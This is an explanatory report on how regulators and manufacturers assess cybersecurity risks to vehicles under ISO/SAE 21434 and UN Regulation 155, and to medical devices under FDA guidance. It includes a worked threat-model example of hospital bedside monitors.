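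FDA expects exploitability to rise over a device's life. It reasons that if a penetration tester exploited a flaw before the device went on sale, attackers will probably find the flaw easier to exploit as time passes. It also wants manufacturers to consider that a flaw may be harder to fix once the device is on the market when they decide which risks are acceptable. So even if a medium rating is correct at submission, it can be the wrong basis for deciding whether to accept the risk.

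### The CVSS formula and physical access

The second of the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 uses only part of CVSS and leaves out the scores for damage. It multiplies four numbers and a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV stands for attack vector (the kind of access needed), AC for attack complexity, PR for privileges required, and UI for user interaction. Each possible rating has a fixed weight, which is higher for easier attacks. If anyone can reach the telematics unit over the phone network with a simple attack that needs no account and no action by the driver, the score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89, the highest possible.

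If the attacker has to touch the unit, AV falls from 0.85 to 0.20 and the score drops to about 0.91. That is the highest score any physical attack can get, and the standard's example scale rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. The method therefore rates every physical attack very low, however easy it is. The third method considers only the attack vector and also rates physical attacks very low. It rates network attacks high and two kinds of closer-range access in between.

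FDA treats the need for physical access as a real obstacle to attackers. In an example from the 2016 guidance, a device has an unused, open communication port, but an attacker could not install new software through it remotely. FDA considers the residual risk acceptable, largely because the attacker would need physical access.

A fixed rating does not account for the fact that an attack on one car can sometimes provide the means to attack many others. Breier and Hou describe a 2016 study in which researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys out of control units from one group of carmakers. With those keys, they could clone a car's remote control from a single radio signal. The CVSS formula would give reading out the master keys the same very low rating as trying to extract a key from a well-tested security chip.

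That study describes one of ten published attacks on vehicle components that Breier and Hou reviewed. All ten required physical access, so both of the simpler methods would have rated them all very low. In eight, the researchers obtained a secret or software shared by many vehicles, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. Breier and Hou picked the ten attacks and included only successful ones, so the count doesn't measure how common such cases are. But a reviewer still has good reason to ask which method produced a very low rating, and whether the attacker could reuse what they got from the first car.

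### Motive and frequency

None of these methods accounts for whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. Thieves have an obvious reason to clone a car key, while few people have any reason to disable a stranger's brakes. If the two attacks take equal effort, they get the same feasibility rating, and the brake attack gets a higher risk value because the harm is worse. A manufacturer might then spend its budget preventing an attack that nobody would try. Feasibility ratings also don't show how many attacks to expect, so the manufacturer can't compare a countermeasure's cost with the harm it would prevent.

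One reply is that manufacturers are bad at guessing motives. St. Jude Medical would have had little reason to expect an investment firm to publicise flaws in its heart devices. Such publicity can make an attack easier for people who want to hurt patients. Breier and Hou say analysts also overlook car owners. An owner has unlimited time with the car and may want to defeat a speed limiter or an emission control, which can harm other people.

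FDA does treat past attacks as a reason to raise a rating. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and FDA wants manufacturers to design these out of their devices. But a lack of past attacks doesn't lower a rating, as the webinar example showed. This makes sense, because a real attack proves that the attack is feasible, while a lack of attacks may only mean that nobody has tried.

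These replies are convincing for a regulator, which must decide whether a product's defences are good enough. They are weaker for a manufacturer choosing between two fixes, because good data on thefts, for example, would help it choose. The manufacturer can still use such data at the treatment step, when it decides which risks to deal with first.

### Whether analysts agree

A feasibility rating is useful to a regulator only if different analysts would reach roughly the same one. No published study seems to have compared TARAs carried out by independent teams on the same vehicle. Breier and Hou, who designed their rules partly to make ratings more consistent, leave such a test to future work.

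Practitioners report that ratings vary. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes how difficult it was to produce realistic and consistent ratings in the first months of using the standard at a parts supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary of that work, analysts had very different ideas of what "window of opportunity" meant. Grimm and colleagues name inconsistent evaluation as one of the two main sources of trouble with TARAs, based on their own industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven vehicle companies. Both accounts rest on experience and do not measure how much ratings differ.

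Similar methods tend to give similar feasibility ratings when given the same inputs. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, compared attack potential with HEAVENS, an older vehicle method that leaves out elapsed time. They ran both methods on all 256 combinations of the other four factors, using a formula to fill in the missing time score. The two ratings matched in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. But Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different inputs, and warn that no points system can remove that uncertainty.

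The closest measurements of such differences come from outside the vehicle industry. For *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ten ways of attacking a system from easiest to hardest. The group broadly agreed that one attack was among the easier ones, but individual rankings varied so widely that a single expert might have given it any of the ten ranks. A vehicle authority that reads one team's TARA is in much the same position as someone who has asked a single expert.

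A more recent study, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), had a much better result. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. Each practised on two examples, then scored 11 CVSS factors and ten others for each threat. The researchers calculated the severity band from these scores instead of asking raters to choose one. Two raters' scores gave the same band 92.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 84.6 to 98.0 percent). This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high if most of the threats belong in the same band.

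The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but the gap between their results suggests that experts agree more on narrow questions with fixed answers than on how hard an attack is overall. Most CVSS questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, are narrow in this way. Attack potential also splits the judgement into parts, but the most heavily weighted part is an estimate of how long it would take to carry out an attack that may never have been tried.

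## 2016 to 2021: Regulation 155 makes a risk assessment a condition of selling a vehicle

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard. The legal duty to assess attacks on vehicles comes from Regulation 155, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2020, 14 months before the standard came out. To get a vehicle type approved under the regulation, a manufacturer must show an authority its risk assessment, and the authority must refuse approval if the assessment falls short.

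### Drafting the rule

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which writes the rules under the 1958 Agreement, started with a guideline that was milder than Regulation 155. According to slides by Guichard, an official at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the Forum adopted it in March 2017, and it called for manufacturers to prevent and detect tampering, warn the driver of an attack and secure their software updates.

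By then a task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air updates was already working on requirements that an authority could certify compliance with. It first met in December 2016, with one chair from the UK and one from Japan. Participants included carmakers, parts suppliers, the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, and the United States (Shields, 2017), although the United States does not use type approval.

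The participants disagreed about whether authorities should check vehicles before sale. Japan submitted proposals for a type-approval regulation in January 2018, but Switzerland proposed self-certification that September, according to the list of drafting papers in *UN Regulation No. 155* on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of documents on vehicle rules. The task force kept type approval and then tested its draft. Its British co-chair reported that the draft "worked and provided value", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity/Software Updates task force update* (2019), though this was the drafters' opinion of their own work.

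The forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2020. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted in favour and one abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2020). It entered into force on 22 January 2021.

The lessons of the trial went into a separate interpretation document, which explains the purpose of each requirement and suggests evidence that could satisfy it. The working party that prepared the regulation endorsed this document as guidance but agreed that the regulation "stands on its own", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2020).

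### A certificate for the manufacturer and an approval for the vehicle

A manufacturer must meet two requirements, the first of which is to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS). The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), requires the manufacturer to send the authority a signed declaration and documents that describe the system. The manufacturer must show that it has processes for finding and rating risks, treating them, testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the time after production until no vehicle of the type is still in use.

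The certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority may check the system at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

The second gate is the approval of each vehicle type. Two vehicles can belong to the same type only if their electronics and external connections share the essential features that matter for cybersecurity, so a new telematics unit might make a vehicle a different type. For each type, the manufacturer must have a valid CSMS certificate and show how it assessed and treated the risks to that type.

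Each gate covers risks the other can miss. A company can have a sensible procedure for risk assessments and still assess a particular car poorly. Even a good assessment describes a car's risks at a single date, and the car may stay on the road for 15 years after that. The regulation also links the two gates. If a certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the company may also lose the vehicle approvals that depended on it.

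Manufacturers could hardly have followed a certified process for cars designed before the regulation existed. If a manufacturer could not have followed one for a car, truck or trailer first approved before July 2024, it may instead show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The regulation also accepts retrospective risk assessments, which can still reveal flaws that need fixing but come too late to influence the basic design.

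One country's authority can issue the certificate and another's can approve the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed making an authority refuse approval unless it had issued the certificate itself, so that one authority would oversee both steps, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026). A month earlier, a British paper had warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

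### What the assessment must cover

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the "critical elements" of the vehicle type and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment". The assessment must consider the individual elements and their interactions with each other and with external systems. It must also consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk".

In the telematics example, the analysts would look for flaws in the unit, then check how the brakes respond to its messages, and then consider the manufacturer's server that sends it updates. The second step matters because flaws often lie where one company's software meets another's, as Checkoway and colleagues found. A carmaker that only collected a separate risk assessment from each supplier would not satisfy paragraph 7.3.3.

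The regulation doesn't define "critical" or "exhaustive". Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), which sets out the Italian approval authority's methods, follows the UN interpretation document on both points. Critical elements can be parts that contribute to safety, environmental protection or theft protection, parts that connect the vehicle to the outside, and gateways between its internal networks. The manufacturer should be able to justify treating an element as critical or not critical. No assessment can cover every conceivable attack, so "exhaustive" presumably means the analysts have covered every critical element, every threat in the annex and anything else a competent colleague would have spotted.

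The regulation's definition of risk includes harm to "the organization or to an individual". FDA's matrix for devices in use and the standard impact ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 are narrower because they exclude the manufacturer's own losses.

Paragraph 7.3.4 then requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks in its own assessment, using "proportionate" mitigations. A carmaker that has recorded a serious risk to the brakes therefore can't leave it untreated. But because each serious risk on record commits the company to more work, its analysts have a reason to record fewer or rate them lower, and the authority has to be able to notice when they do.

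In the interpretation document, "protect" means "mitigate", although a negligible risk may need no mitigation. ISO/SAE 21434 is more permissive because it also lets a manufacturer share a risk through insurance or retain it. Insurance might cover the carmaker's costs after an attack on the brakes but would not prevent the crash, so insurance alone probably would not satisfy paragraph 7.3.4.

### The threats and mitigations in Annex 5

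Part A of Annex 5 gives 67 numbered examples of attacks and weaknesses under 30 headings. They range from break-ins at the manufacturer's servers to owners who falsify their mileage. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations for systems outside it. Three entries show how the parts fit together:

| Entry | Threat in Part A | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Staff abuse their access to a back-end server | Security controls on the server to minimise the risk of insider attack (Part C) |
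| 11.1 | Malicious messages travel over the vehicle's internal network | Measures to detect such messages "should be considered" (Part B) |
| 12.4 | Someone compromises the software provider's cryptographic keys, which allows a false update | Security controls for storing keys (Part B) |

Entry 11.1 describes the last stage of the 2015 Jeep attack, and other entries cover the earlier stages, such as bypassing the separation between networks. An authority can therefore check a risk assessment against a list of attacks that other people have thought of. FDA's 2014 guidance did not include such a list for its reviewers.

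The mitigations are much less specific than the threats. For software bugs, weak cryptography and needlessly open internet ports, the mitigation in Part B is to follow "cybersecurity best practices" for software and hardware development, which any manufacturer will say it does. The parts also don't quite match, because Part C has mitigations for three kinds of physical data loss, numbered 30.1 to 30.3, that Part A does not list.

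A manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A but can conclude that a threat does not apply. For example, entry 4.2 is the Sybil attack, in which an attacker imitates many vehicles by radio. If a car has no radio for communicating with other vehicles, its manufacturer can rate the threat "not relevant" and explain why.

The manufacturer must use all the mitigations in Parts B and C that are relevant to the risks it has identified. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one. For older designs, it may also do this if the listed mitigation is technically infeasible. The interpretation document is slightly more generous, letting a manufacturer argue simply that a different mitigation suits the risk, and support the argument with a risk rating, so that it can adopt better defences as they appear. In all these cases, the manufacturer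 has to make the argument, and the authority decides whether to accept it.

### Checks, tests and refusals

Under paragraph 5.1.1, the authority or its technical service first checks documents to verify that the manufacturer has gathered the necessary information from its suppliers and documented its risk assessment, test results and mitigations. It also verifies that the manufacturer has designed suitable security measures into the vehicle, can detect and respond to attacks, and logs enough data to investigate them.

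Paragraph 5.1.2 then requires tests on a vehicle to verify that it has the documented security measures. The authority or technical service tests a sample of these measures, alone or with the manufacturer. The sample must focus on risks rated high in the assessment, but not be limited to them.

This saves effort, but it lets the manufacturer's ratings influence which measures the testers examine. For example, some methods rate every physical attack very low. A carmaker that used one of them would steer the testers away from the diagnostic port, even if an attack through it were easy. A careful tester would therefore include some low-rated risks in the sample, as the regulation allows.

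Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority "shall refuse" approval if the manufacturer has failed any of the requirements for vehicle types. The paragraph names four failures in particular:

- The manufacturer did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, or did not consider all the risks related to the threats in Part A.
- It did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or its mitigations were not proportionate.
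- It did not adequately secure any part of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software, services or data.
- It did not do enough testing before approval to verify that its security measures work.

Paragraph 5.1.4 also requires the authority to refuse approval if it has not received enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If the authority can't tell whether the telematics unit is secure, for example, it doesn't have to find a flaw in the unit to refuse approval.

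"Shall" means the authority has no choice about what to do once it finds a failure, but it has wide discretion in deciding whether there is one. Two authorities could read the same assessment and disagree about whether the mitigations are "proportionate" or the testing "sufficient". The regulation requires authorities to tell each other about refusals, to make it harder for a manufacturer to take a rejected vehicle to a more lenient authority. In Italy, the manufacturer must also declare on the application form that no other authority has refused to approve the type.

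### What the manufacturer hands over

The manufacturer submits a formal package with its application, including a description and diagram of the relevant systems, documents on "the outcome of its risk assessment and the identified risks", the mitigations and how they address those risks, the tests and their results, and an account of how it dealt with its suppliers. The authority or technical service must keep the package available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

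The manufacturer may keep any other relevant material itself, but must open it for inspection at the time of approval and retain it for the same ten years. Since the package need only describe the outcome of the assessment, the step-by-step attack paths and the points behind each feasibility rating can stay at the company's offices. An inspector may have to visit those offices to find out why the analysts rated an attack "low".

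This arrangement protects the full TARA, which would be useful to an attacker and may contain suppliers' trade secrets. But if somebody later attacks the car in a way that the analysts had dismissed, the authority may not have their reasoning in its own files. The manufacturer must still make enough information available, in confidence, for proper checks, even if that information includes trade secrets.

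### The legal status of ISO/SAE 21434

The regulation does not require manufacturers to follow ISO/SAE 21434. It mentions the standard only in a footnote, as one of three examples. The footnote is attached to a requirement that authorities and technical services employ people who know about cybersecurity and automotive risk assessment.

The interpretation document links the two. According to Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, manufacturers can use the standard as evidence for most of the requirements. For paragraph 7.3.3, the document cites the clause on TARA methods as a description of an exhaustive risk assessment. The ministry also says that it doesn't require certification before it audits a CSMS, but that manufacturers should show it any certificates they have.

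A carmaker may therefore use another method, but it would have to persuade an inspector that this method is just as thorough, while a competitor that followed the standard could cite clauses the inspector already knows. That is a strong practical reason to follow the standard, but doing so is not enough for approval. A TARA starts from the vehicle's assets, and the regulation has its own list of threats, so the manufacturer must also go through Annex 5 and show where its TARA deals with each entry.

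### Spoofed satellite signals and the risk of box-ticking

A manufacturer given a fixed list may write a line against each entry and stop there. The duty to consider "any other relevant risk" is meant to prevent this, but it's harder to enforce than the list. An inspector can spot a missing Annex 5 entry in minutes but has to think of an unlisted threat before objecting that it's missing.

A dispute over entry 4.1 shows another way a list can mislead. The entry covers attackers who pose as a legitimate source and send a vehicle false messages, such as satellite-navigation messages. The listed mitigation is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". When the regulation entered into force, navigation satellites did not yet offer a public service that carmakers could use to check cryptographically that a signal came from a real satellite. Yet a natural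 reading of the mitigation is that cars must make this check.

SAE International asked for a clarification in 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records the debate at a working party session in January 2023. SAE's expert wanted to drop the example until the technology was widely used in production. The American expert agreed that the method was not available and added that other technology could perform equally well. The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert accepted this but said the example could become a requirement in practice, as had already happened to a Tier 2 supplier (a company that supplies the carmaker's own suppliers).

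The British expert was right about the text. Under paragraph 7.3.4, a carmaker could argue that the listed mitigation was insufficient and instead compare the satellite position with data from the car's other sensors. Annex 5 suggests comparing data from different sources to counter another threat, the manipulation of sensors. But only the carmaker can make this argument to the authority. A supplier two steps down the chain sees a line in a contract, which its customer may have copied from the annex without considering alternatives. SAE gave only one case, so it's hard to say how common the problem is.

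The forum adopted an amendment in 2023 to improve the examples of spoofing, but the current text still includes satellite-navigation messages. Protection against this kind of spoofing has since improved somewhat. Europe's Galileo system planned to make message authentication available to all users on 24 July 2025, four and a half years after the regulation came into force, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. The service makes spoofing harder but does not prevent it, as EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* acknowledges, so a carmaker that ticked off entry 4.1 because it had installed a suitable receiver would still have some risk to assess.

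The interpretation document does try to discourage box-ticking. Under the Italian authority's methods, a manufacturer fails the CSMS requirement on risk treatment if it applies mitigations "from a control catalogue without consideration of how they contribute" to a vehicle's security. It also fails if it assesses systems in isolation or treats the risk assessment as a one-off. An inspector can use these criteria against a manufacturer that has an answer for every Annex 5 entry but can't explain how those answers relate to its own cars.

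Governments still seem to trust the list more than the general duty. In April 2026 the UK proposed new Annex 5 entries for companies that operate automated vehicles, because an intruder in an operator's computers could send commands to its cars. Paragraph 7.3.3 arguably covers this threat already, since an operator's workstation is an external system that interacts with the vehicle. But the UK argued that the regulation does not define how manufacturers should manage such risks, and suggested dealing with them in Annex 5.

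## 2018 to 2026: FDA sets out what a submitted threat model should contain

FDA's guidance describes the kind of analysis the agency wants to see, rather than listing threats as Annex 5 of Regulation 155 does. The guidance grew from 24 pages in a 2018 draft to 60 pages in the current version, dated February 2026. It is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

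### From two tiers to one set of recommendations

In its 2014 guidance, FDA recommended that manufacturers identify threats. In a draft replacement from October 2018, it recommended a threat model of the whole system, including risks from the supply chain, design, production and deployment. It also recommended detailed system diagrams and a "cybersecurity bill of materials", a list of software and hardware components that could have vulnerabilities.

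The draft divided devices into two tiers. A device belonged in Tier 1 if it could connect to another product or a network and if an incident could directly harm multiple patients. FDA's examples included pacemakers, dialysis devices and insulin pumps. All other devices belonged in Tier 2. The draft recommended that manufacturers of Tier 1 devices document every design control it listed. Manufacturers of Tier 2 devices could leave out a control if they gave a reason based on risk.

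These tiers did not follow FDA's three device classes. A Class II infusion pump could be in Tier 1, while a Class III device for removing plaque from heart arteries could be in Tier 2 if it had no connections.

The tiers were easy to apply to a pacemaker but harder to apply to a bedside monitor, which delivers no treatment. Its manufacturer could argue that the monitor belonged in Tier 2 because an attack would harm patients only indirectly, by delaying their care. The manufacturer also had an incentive to argue this, since Tier 2 could mean less work.

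FDA never finalised the draft, which recommended a threat model without explaining how to make one. In 2021, MITRE and MDIC published a playbook that explains how to make one, and FDA now cites it as an educational resource.

In April 2022 FDA issued a second draft, which dropped the tiers and recommended the same types of documents for all devices, with the amount depending on cybersecurity risk. It recommended that manufacturers analyse harm to multiple patients, previously a criterion for Tier 1, in every submission. FDA also added three features that remain central to the guidance: the assumption that hospital networks are hostile, a set of four "architecture views", and a request that manufacturers justify their threat modelling method. A software bill of materials (SBOM) replaced the earlier list, which had also included hardware components.

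Congress passed section 524B that December, and FDA published the final guidance on 27 September 2023. FDA (2023) explained in the official notice that it was acting because cyber threats had become more numerous, frequent and severe. The law firm Hogan Lovells compared the final version with the draft in *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions* and picked out three additions: language from the PATCH Act (the bill behind section 524B), a discussion of devices that exchange data with other products, and advice on matching the documentation to the risk. The draft had already included this last principle, but FDA added an appendix explaining how to apply it. The final version also treats monitoring and responding to threats as countermeasures, alongside preventing and mitigating them.

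FDA issued a further draft in March 2024 and finalised it in June 2025, with a new section on complying with section 524B. A new version of FDA's quality-system rule took effect on 2 February 2026, and FDA revised the guidance the next day, mainly to update its references to the rule. A manufacturer whose threat model met the June 2025 recommendations probably had little to change.

### What the analysis should cover

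Suppose a manufacturer sells bedside monitors to hospitals. Each monitor measures one patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm if a reading passes a set limit. It sends the readings over the hospital's network to a central station, where nurses can watch the whole ward. The central station copies the readings into the hospital's electronic records. It also receives new software from the manufacturer's update server and passes it on to the monitors. Technicians service a monitor by plugging a laptop into its USB port.

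FDA recommends a threat model of the whole "medical device system", which includes the networks, servers and other devices the monitor connects to. This covers the hospital's network and records system, even though the manufacturer does not control them. An intruder in the records system might be able to reach the central station, and the patient would be in the same danger whoever owned the records system.

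FDA also wants the threat model to capture risks from the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, interoperation with other devices, maintenance and decommissioning, because a traditional safety analysis might overlook them. For the monitor, the analysts might consider these possibilities:

- A supplier provides network software with a flaw that attackers already know about.
- An infected computer in the factory loads malware onto new monitors.
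- A hospital installs the monitors without changing a default password.
- The records system sends messages that crash the central station.
- A technician's laptop carries an infection from one hospital to the next.
- A hospital sells an old monitor that still holds its network password and patients' names.

Supply-chain flaws have already raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices. FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in components that many manufacturers had bought from the same suppliers.

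Manufacturers can use any threat modelling method, or several, but they should explain their choice to help a reviewer judge whether it suits the product. The STRIDE checklist would partly suit the monitor, because analysts can apply it to each part and connection in turn. It would not by itself prompt them to consider what happens when every monitor on a ward fails together, so the manufacturer might add a second method.

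### The hostile hospital network

The threat model should state its assumptions about the system and where it will be used. FDA's example is that hospital networks are "inherently hostile", so it recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which data travels.

An attacker who can alter packets could change a dangerously low oxygen reading into a normal one. If the monitor attaches a cryptographic proof of origin to every message, the central station can detect the change and reject the message.

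This proof does not stop replay. The attacker could record an hour of normal readings and play them back while the patient gets worse, and every message would still carry a genuine proof. Each message therefore also needs a counter or time stamp so that the central station can detect old readings.

Cryptography cannot guarantee that a message arrives, so an attacker who drops packets can always cut the monitor off. The manufacturer has to make this failure visible and limit its effects. For example, the central station could sound an alarm when readings stop, and the monitor could keep measuring and sound its own alarm at the bedside.

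Under this assumption, a manufacturer can't use the hospital's firewall to justify accepting a risk. It can still recommend a firewall in the instructions, but the monitor has to stay safe if the firewall fails. FDA similarly wants manufacturers to control the risks in the worst environment they expect, such as the least secure network configuration.

If a manufacturer assumes that the hospital network is hostile, a hospital with a well-run network pays for protections it may never need, and managing secret keys on thousands of monitors takes work. But the manufacturer sells the same monitor to hospitals with good and bad networks and can't inspect them all. Attackers have also got into hospital networks before. FDA cites WannaCry, ransomware that affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world. FDA gives the hostile network only as an example of an assumption, so a manufacturer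 could make a milder one but would have to justify it.

### Architecture views of the monitor

An architecture view is a diagram of the system with explanatory text. FDA recommends enough detail for an engineer or reviewer to follow data, software and commands from any part of the system to any other. Manufacturers should provide at least a global system view, a multi-patient harm view, an updatability and patchability view, and one or more security use case views.

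The **global system view** shows the device and all its internal and external connections, including update servers, cloud services and the networks of hospitals or patients' homes. A simple version for the monitor has four direct connections:

| Connection | What passes over it | What the manufacturer does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and central station | Readings and alarms in one direction, alarm limits and patient names in the other | The hospital network |
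| Central station and electronic records | Readings and patient names | The hospital network and the records system |
| Update server and central station | New software for the station and the monitors | The internet and the hospital network |
| Technician's laptop and monitor | Settings, logs and software | Where else the technician has used the laptop |

The table shows that software can reach a monitor from the server or the laptop. If the threat model considers only malicious updates from the server, the reviewer can ask about the laptop.

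The **updatability and patchability view** shows the path an update takes from the manufacturer to the device. FDA's example is an update to the unit a clinic uses to program heart implants. The update will probably cross technology outside the manufacturer's control on its way from the update server to that unit, so the design should protect it along the whole path. For the bedside monitor, the manufacturer could sign each update and have the monitor check the signature itself. If only the central station checked it, an attacker who took over the station could send false software to every monitor. The view should also cover what happens if the connection fails halfway through an update.

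The **security use case views** cover every function through which an attack could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For the monitor, these functions include sounding an alarm, changing an alarm limit and sending readings. FDA also wants manufacturers to consider different operating states, such as power-on and standby, because defences can differ between them. A monitor might reject unsigned commands during normal use but accept them for a few seconds while it starts up.

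Several use cases can share a view if their security is the same. For example, one diagram can cover both changing an alarm limit and sending a reading if both use the same protocol with the same protections. The manufacturer would still rate the two risks separately. Changing the limit is clinically riskier, because a wrong limit could silence every later alarm.

### When every monitor restarts at once

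In the **multi-patient harm view**, manufacturers explain how the device and the system around it resist or respond to attacks that could harm several patients. FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart at the same time, but does not work through it.

Suppose the ward has 24 monitors and four nurses. A flaw in the monitors' network software lets anyone on the network restart a monitor with a malformed message, and a restart takes two minutes.

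In a device-by-device analysis, analysts consider one monitor. The central station shows that it has lost contact with bed 7, and a nurse goes to the patient and stays until the monitor works again. Serious harm is unlikely with a nurse at the bedside, so the analysts might reasonably rate the severity as minor and accept the risk.

For the multi-patient harm view, they consider what one attacker could do to the whole ward. All 24 monitors run the same software on the same network, so the attacker can send the message to all of them within seconds. If each of the four nurses stays with one patient, nobody is watching the other 20. The attacker can also repeat the message every two minutes so that the monitors never recover. A patient whose heart stops during the attack could die before anyone notices.

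Both analyses cover the same flaw, but the first counted the nurse as a safeguard. A nurse can stand in for one failed monitor for a few minutes, but four nurses can't stand in for 24. An analyst who assessed each monitor separately would count the nurse as a safeguard every time and miss the risk of all 24 failing at once.

Statistics on accidental restarts would not reveal the problem either, because they treat each restart as independent of the others.

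The wider analysis also leads to different countermeasures. If the team considered only one monitor, it might just shorten the restart. To protect the whole ward, the team could separate the network software from the software that measures the patient and sounds alarms, so that one can restart without stopping the other. FDA recommends this kind of isolation to protect critical functions when an attacker has compromised part of a device.

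The team would then look for other ways to reach every monitor at once, such as through the update server or the central station. A secret key shared by all the monitors would be another route, because an attacker could take it from one monitor and use it against the rest. FDA's 2018 draft addressed that risk by recommending different communication keys for each device.

FDA also includes functions that are not medical in themselves. If the central station's staff-rota display runs on the same computer as the patient alarms, an attacker who broke into the rota might be able to silence the alarms. The rota therefore belongs in the view, even though FDA would not regulate it as a medical device.

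Rating the risk is harder than finding it, because FDA's five severity levels describe the injury to a patient but not how many patients are injured. One death and 20 deaths are both "catastrophic". FDA acknowledges that manufacturers may need to assess multi-patient risks differently but gives no method, so each manufacturer must choose its own and each reviewer must judge that choice.

### The details of each communication path

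FDA recommends that manufacturers analyse all communications in the system, including indirect paths through other parts, whether or not the device's intended use involves them. In the monitor example, the monitor, central station, records system, update server and laptop form ten pairs. Four pairs communicate directly and six through other parts, so even this small system has ten paths to consider.

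An appendix to the guidance lists the details FDA wants for each path. The table applies some of them to the path a nurse at the central station uses to change an alarm limit on a monitor.

| Detail | What the manufacturer could report |
|---|---|
| Content | Commands that set new limits, and data that confirms them |
| Protocol | Its name and version, and the network port it uses |
| Unused functions | A remote restart command left over from testing, with evidence that nobody can activate it |
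| Users and access | Nurses can change alarm limits, but only technicians can change network settings |
| Authentication | The algorithm and key length, and where the monitor checks the proof of origin |
| Keys and passwords | How the factory creates each key, where the monitor stores it and how the hospital can replace it |
| Sessions | How the station and the monitor open and close a connection, and how they stop an attacker from reusing an old one |
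| Unexpected events | If the connection fails during a change, the monitor keeps the old limit and the station shows an error |
| Evidence | Links to the related hazards, countermeasures, tests and software components |

The row on unused functions is easy to neglect because the manufacturer never expects anyone to use them. But an attacker who found the leftover restart command could use it instead of the malformed message.

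FDA also recommends a detailed analysis by cryptography experts if the manufacturer has invented its own algorithm or modified a standard one. For a standard algorithm, the manufacturer can report its name, the key length and how the system uses it.

The appendix has become somewhat less strict. In the 2022 draft, FDA recommended that the views include "at least" these details, while the current version presents them as examples to consider. The list is nearly the same, except that FDA has added security settings and their default values.

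### Tracing a threat to a test

FDA has asked manufacturers to link more of their documents over time. The table in its 2014 guidance and a matrix in the 2018 draft connected countermeasures to risks. The 2022 draft added test reports. Since 2023, FDA has recommended that the security risk management report connect the threat model, the risk assessment, the SBOM and the tests.

For the monitor, one such chain could start in the threat model with the malformed message that restarts every monitor. The risk assessment would rate this threat before and after the countermeasure, separating the network software from the alarm software. The test report would describe fuzz testing, in which testers sent a monitor large numbers of malformed messages and checked that it kept measuring and could still sound an alarm. The SBOM would identify the version of the network software that the testers used.

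A reviewer can follow the chain in either direction, looking for threats that have no test and tests that address no listed threat. The link to the SBOM also helps after the device goes on sale. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the manufacturer can quickly see which countermeasures depend on that component.

Like the 2014 table, a complete chain can still leave out a threat that nobody considered. The architecture views partly address this by giving the reviewer a description of the system to compare with the list of threats. If the global view shows a USB port that the threat model never mentions, the reviewer has found a gap without inventing an attack. But the manufacturer also draws the views. If its engineers have forgotten the port, both documents may omit it, and the reviewer would need other evidence, such as a penetration test, to discover it.

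### How much to submit

FDA expects the amount of documentation to grow with the cybersecurity risk. For a simple, unconnected thermometer, the manufacturer may need to describe only the device's own hardware and software and a small number of countermeasures. If the same thermometer connects to a network or controls a safety-critical treatment, FDA expects more design work and documentation.

A device's cybersecurity risk can differ from its risk from ordinary software errors. A device with safety-critical software may be hard to attack because of its design, while one with less critical software may be easy to attack.

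The number of views grows most noticeably as devices become more complex. FDA expects that a device with a single hardware connection, such as a USB port, will probably need only one global view, one multi-patient harm view, one updatability view and a few use case views. A device with wireless connections, cloud services or a commercial operating system may need several multi-patient harm and updatability views, because an attacker could have several ways to harm many patients and the manufacturer could have several ways to update the device.

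A device with only a USB port still needs a multi-patient harm view, because a technician might use the same infected USB stick on every device in a ward. The attack would spread more slowly than it would over a network.

If one view already captures the risks of another, or the threat model already contains a view, manufacturers can refer to it instead of repeating the information. They should explain why they have left out any view that is not appropriate for the device. A manufacturer of the unconnected thermometer could explain that an attacker would have to tamper with each one by hand, so a multi-patient harm view would add nothing. It would be harder to justify omitting the updatability view on the grounds that a networked monitor has no way to be updated. FDA counts secure and timely updates among its five security objectives, so that explanation would reveal a weakness in the design.

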